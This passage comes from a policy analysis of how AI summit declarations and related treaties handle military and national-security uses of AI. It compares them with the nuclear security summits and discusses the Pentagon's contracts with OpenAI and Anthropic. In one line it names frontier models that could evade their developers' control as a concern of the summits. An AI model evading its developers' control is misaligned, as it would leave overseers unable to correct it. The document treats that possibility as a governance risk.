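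The industry could make reviews routine without a law, as nuclear power operators did. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw on nuclear power and aviation to conclude that voluntary schemes can serve an important function for AI too. But the nuclear operators' reviews cover a whole industry, while the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI cover two companies that already ranked near the top for safety. A compliance review also needs a framework to check a company against, and eight of the Seoul signatories still had none in late 2025.

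## Whether national-security exclusions limit AI summits in the same way

At each nuclear summit, leaders wrote at least one sentence accepting responsibility for weapons material. The main AI summit declarations have no equivalent sentence about armed forces. Yet the United States, which signed all of them except the Paris statement, has used frontier models for military purposes. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon runs commercial models on both classified and unclassified systems.

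### Silence in the summit texts

The Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, neither mentions nor excludes military use of AI. It lists housing, health and justice among the areas where AI was already in use, and expresses particular concern about what the most capable models could do in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It defines frontier AI by what a model can do rather than by who uses it, so its warning of catastrophic harm applies equally to a model in a defence ministry.

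The New Delhi declaration does not mention military systems either. Governments agreed to work together "while respecting national sovereignty", a phrase they could cite if asked about their military systems, though it could cover almost anything else. The Paris statement comes slightly closer to the subject because it lists humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, among questions for global reflection.

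The governments at Seoul used narrower wording. In the text that the Australian government published, ministers accept a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, which would not cover a model that a company built only for an army. They describe the weapons danger as a model that helps "non-state actors" obtain chemical or biological weapons, much as the nuclear summits had concentrated on terrorists. But they also wrote that it was imperative to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", so the narrower wording is not an exclusion.

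The Frontier AI Safety Commitments make no exception for military customers either. The full text, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, covers any general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones.

### Express exclusions in other agreements

The EU's AI Act does exclude AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or a private company. According to its preamble, the Act still covers systems sold for both military and civilian purposes, and it covers a military system if someone uses it for civilian purposes, even temporarily.

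The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence entirely. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that they still respect international law and their own democratic institutions. A government can therefore keep an intelligence agency's use of AI for surveillance outside the treaty, but the agency remains subject to human rights law.

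Governments agreed at the United Nations in 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. When the General Assembly set up both in August 2025, it limited them to the non-military domain, so the indicators DFRLab hopes for would not cover military AI.

| Text | What it says about military use | Is there an exclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Nothing | No |
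| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | Nothing, but governments' role concerns "commercially or publicly available" models | Not expressly |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Nothing | No |
| Paris statement (2025) | A mention of humanitarian law | No |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Nothing | No |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Leaves out systems with exclusively military, defence or national security purposes | Yes |
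| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Leaves out national defence, and lets governments leave out national security | Yes |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue (2025) | Limits both to the non-military domain | Yes |

The 2005 Amendment to the nuclear physical protection treaty resembles the last three rows, but its exclusion is broader than the AI Act's. The Amendment excludes any facility that contains military material, even if the facility also holds civilian material. The AI Act excludes a use rather than a product, so the same product can still be covered for its other uses.

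The Bletchley Declaration's silence on military AI gives critics a slightly stronger case than an explicit exclusion would. They can argue that a government that signed it accepted that frontier models are dangerous wherever they run, including on its own military networks. But this argument has little practical force because the declaration is not binding.

### The separate meetings on military AI

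Governments discuss military AI in other forums. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) describes these talks up to the end of 2024. The oldest began in 2013 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons and concern autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. After more than a decade, the participants had not agreed on a definition of these weapons. Since 2023, governments have also discussed AI that helps officers analyse intelligence, plan operations and choose targets.

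The Netherlands began a series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 63 countries adopted a non-binding list of 20 actions called the Blueprint for Action. They affirmed that international law applies to military AI and that humans remain responsible for its use. China, India and Israel attended but did not join. The hosts did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. The United States and China did not sign.

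The United States had launched its own declaration on military AI in 2023, and 58 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024. To attract endorsements, American officials removed a passage about AI in the command of nuclear weapons, because some governments thought the passage would make those weapons look legitimate.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. It asks the secretary-general to collect and publish governments' views. Russia objected that the resolution would fragment existing talks and that it reflected the views of a group that was not inclusive.

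France held a meeting on military AI alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. Governments there issued a declaration promising not to let weapons that use AI make life-and-death decisions entirely outside human control. Far fewer governments signed it than signed the summit's main statement, and the United States and China were not among them.

Military AI therefore has several forums of its own, whereas the nuclear summits ended without choosing one for military material. But these forums mostly consider whether commanders stay in control and obey the law, while the early AI summits considered whether a model is itself dangerous, for instance because it could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade its developers' control. The subjects overlap a little. One working group under the American declaration deals with testing, safeguards against errors and human override, and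 the Blueprint says governments need to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. As Palayer and Bruun describe them, however, neither text requires anything like the safety frameworks and risk thresholds that companies promised at Seoul.

### Why Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris

Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the main Paris statement, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Britain and the United States did not sign. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it", according to an AFP report in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard.

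Britain objected that the text said too little about security. It meant dangers from AI that it wanted governments to address together, whereas "national security" in exclusion clauses refers to activities that a government wants to keep to itself. A few days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests that the concern was genuine. Britain may also have been reluctant to sign without the United States. A spokesman for the prime minister said only that Britain would sign what it judged to be in its national interest.

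The American objections were different. According to CSIS, the United States reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI also cites a report in The Times that Washington had insisted the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. None of these objections concerned armed forces, so the two refusals are not evidence that governments avoid AI agreements that touch on their militaries.

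### Why AI has no figure like 83 per cent

Military nuclear material is a separate physical stock, since a kilogram of HEU in a warhead cannot also be in a research reactor. NTI could therefore estimate that 83 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material was outside civilian programmes. Analysts disagree about the amounts and categories, but they are counting tonnes of the same two materials.

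No comparable figure exists for AI, and it is unclear what one would measure. The same model can help a student with an essay and an intelligence analyst with a report. One could count contracts, users or computing power, but each would give a different military share, and none would show how much of the danger comes from military use. *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy, states that "Nuclear arsenals were countable. AI capabilities are not." The commentary is mainly about verification, and it predicts that any AI agreement governments cannot verify will struggle under strategic pressure.

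Civilian pledges can also make military AI safer when both sectors use the same models. If a company finds a dangerous ability in a model and removes it before release, a military version built from that model will probably lack it too, whereas better guards at a research reactor do not protect a warhead depot. Several companies that made the Seoul commitments also supply the Pentagon, so some of the people who carry out those commitments work on the same models that the military uses.

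However, a defence ministry may ask a company to train the military version of a model on secret data or make it refuse fewer requests. The results of the civilian safety tests may then no longer apply to the version in use. The Pentagon already uses versions that companies have tuned for government work.

### A published safety framework and a classified model

Suppose a company has published a safety framework, as it promised at Seoul. It tests a new model, finds that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, trains it to refuse such requests, and releases it. A defence ministry then asks for a version that refuses less often, for use on its classified network, because analysts who study an enemy's weapons programme need answers that the public should not get.

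| Seoul pledge | Does it apply to the classified version? | Who could tell if the company kept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, the same framework can cover both versions | Anyone |
| Assess risks before deployment, including how people might use or misuse the model | Yes, and the new users and fewer refusals call for a new assessment | The company, and the ministry if the company shares the results |
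| Deploy only if the risk stays below the company's thresholds | Yes, though the company may decide that vetted users make the model less risky | The company, and the ministry if the company shares the results |
| Invest in protecting unreleased model weights | Yes, though others may help to run the network | The company and whoever runs the network |
| Report publicly on how it carries out its framework | In part, since it may withhold information that would increase risk | The public, but only from what the company publishes |
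| Share more detail with trusted parties, such as its home government | Yes | The company and that government |

All the pledges still apply, but the public could check only the first with any confidence. The last pledge is also awkward if the ministry belongs to the company's home government. Under the Seoul text, that government may help set the thresholds and receive details that the company withholds from the public. In this example, it is also the customer asking for fewer refusals. A civilian body such as a safety institute could review the military version instead, but the commitments do not require this.

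OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 2026) shows how a real agreement deals with some of these problems. It quotes parts of the company's contract with the Pentagon, now called the Department of War. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI sets three limits of its own: the models may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions like those in social credit systems.

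OpenAI says it will not supply models without safety training. It provides them only through the cloud and runs its own safety controls, including programs called classifiers that can flag forbidden uses. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are also involved. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. These arrangements give a private company a view of military activity that foreign experts rarely get at a warhead depot. But the company is checking on its own customer, and outsiders cannot see what it finds.

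The limit on weapons also applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Elsewhere, the quoted clause does not forbid the system from controlling such weapons on its own. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by changing its policy. However, the quoted text gives a date for one directive on autonomous weapons but not for the other rules. OpenAI's stronger point is that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which this agreement does not allow. Neither safeguard rules out a cloud model that suggests targets to an officer, who then decides whether to attack.

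#### What outsiders have learned about the contracts

Much of what the public knows about such contracts comes from a lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained from the Pentagon. They cover contracts worth up to $200 million each that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025 to build prototypes for military use.

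In one document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", much like the request in the example. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this an early draft and said it had rejected the wording. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and no document was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but hours later said to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. OpenAI may well be right, but outsiders cannot confirm this without the final text.

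Members of Congress have also complained of secrecy. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) accuses the Pentagon of expanding its use of AI, including in the war in Iran, while releasing "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

#### When a company refuses

Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to restrict the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that the contract allow use for "all lawful purposes", and it designated the company a supply chain risk after negotiations broke down.

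On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to use their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026, *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic*). By 10 September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work away from Anthropic, a senior official told Vincent and other reporters. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

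Governments control their own military nuclear material and do not need a supplier's agreement on how to use it, so the nuclear summits had no close equivalent to this dispute. An AI company can refuse some military uses of its model even if no summit text mentions them. But one company's refusal did not keep frontier models off the Pentagon's classified networks, because the Pentagon replaced Anthropic within months.

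### What the omission costs and what it may buy

One argument against excluding military AI is that summits then discuss chatbots and workforce training but not some of AI's most serious uses, such as target selection. Palayer and Bruun cite reports of AI being used in the fighting in Gaza and Ukraine, where mistakes can kill people. The separate military track does not fully make up for the exclusion, because the United States and China, which lead in developing the technology, both declined to sign its 2026 declaration.

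The opposite view is that both countries took part only because the summit texts left out military use. China signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts, none of which sets limits on military use, but refused to join the Blueprint on military AI. The list of New Delhi signatories published by India's Ministry of External Affairs includes seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries, all except Pakistan and North Korea. It is unlikely that all seven would endorse rules for how they use AI in war.

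This record is suggestive but not conclusive. China did not join the Seoul ministerial statement, even though it also does not mention military use, and Palayer and Bruun say China's reasons are unclear. The United States refused the Paris statement for reasons unrelated to its armed forces. The New Delhi declaration may have attracted many countries mainly because it required little of them. A modest sentence on responsibility for military AI, like the one on military material in the nuclear communiqués, might not have driven any country away. In 2016, nuclear-armed governments refused a joint statement on military material but still attended the summit.

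Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the RUSI commentary on Paris, favours separate talks about the security risks of the most advanced models. He thinks Washington would accept these more readily than broad regulation, and that China, the United States and Britain all want to keep criminals and terrorists from using such models against them. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy sees the same shared interest but is less hopeful. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed no framework. In talks two years earlier, the United States had sent technical experts to discuss catastrophic risks, while Chinese diplomats concentrated on American controls on chip exports.

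Talks of this kind would resemble the nuclear summits, where governments cooperated against terrorists but largely left out their own armed forces. They could leave out less of the danger than the nuclear summits did as long as armies and the public use much the same models, but this may change. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* reports that the Pentagon might get early versions of models from Reflection, a company that had not yet released a model publicly and was not among the original Seoul signatories. Such a model would fall outside the Seoul ministers' wording about "commercially or publicly available" AI, and the public would have no civilian version to examine.
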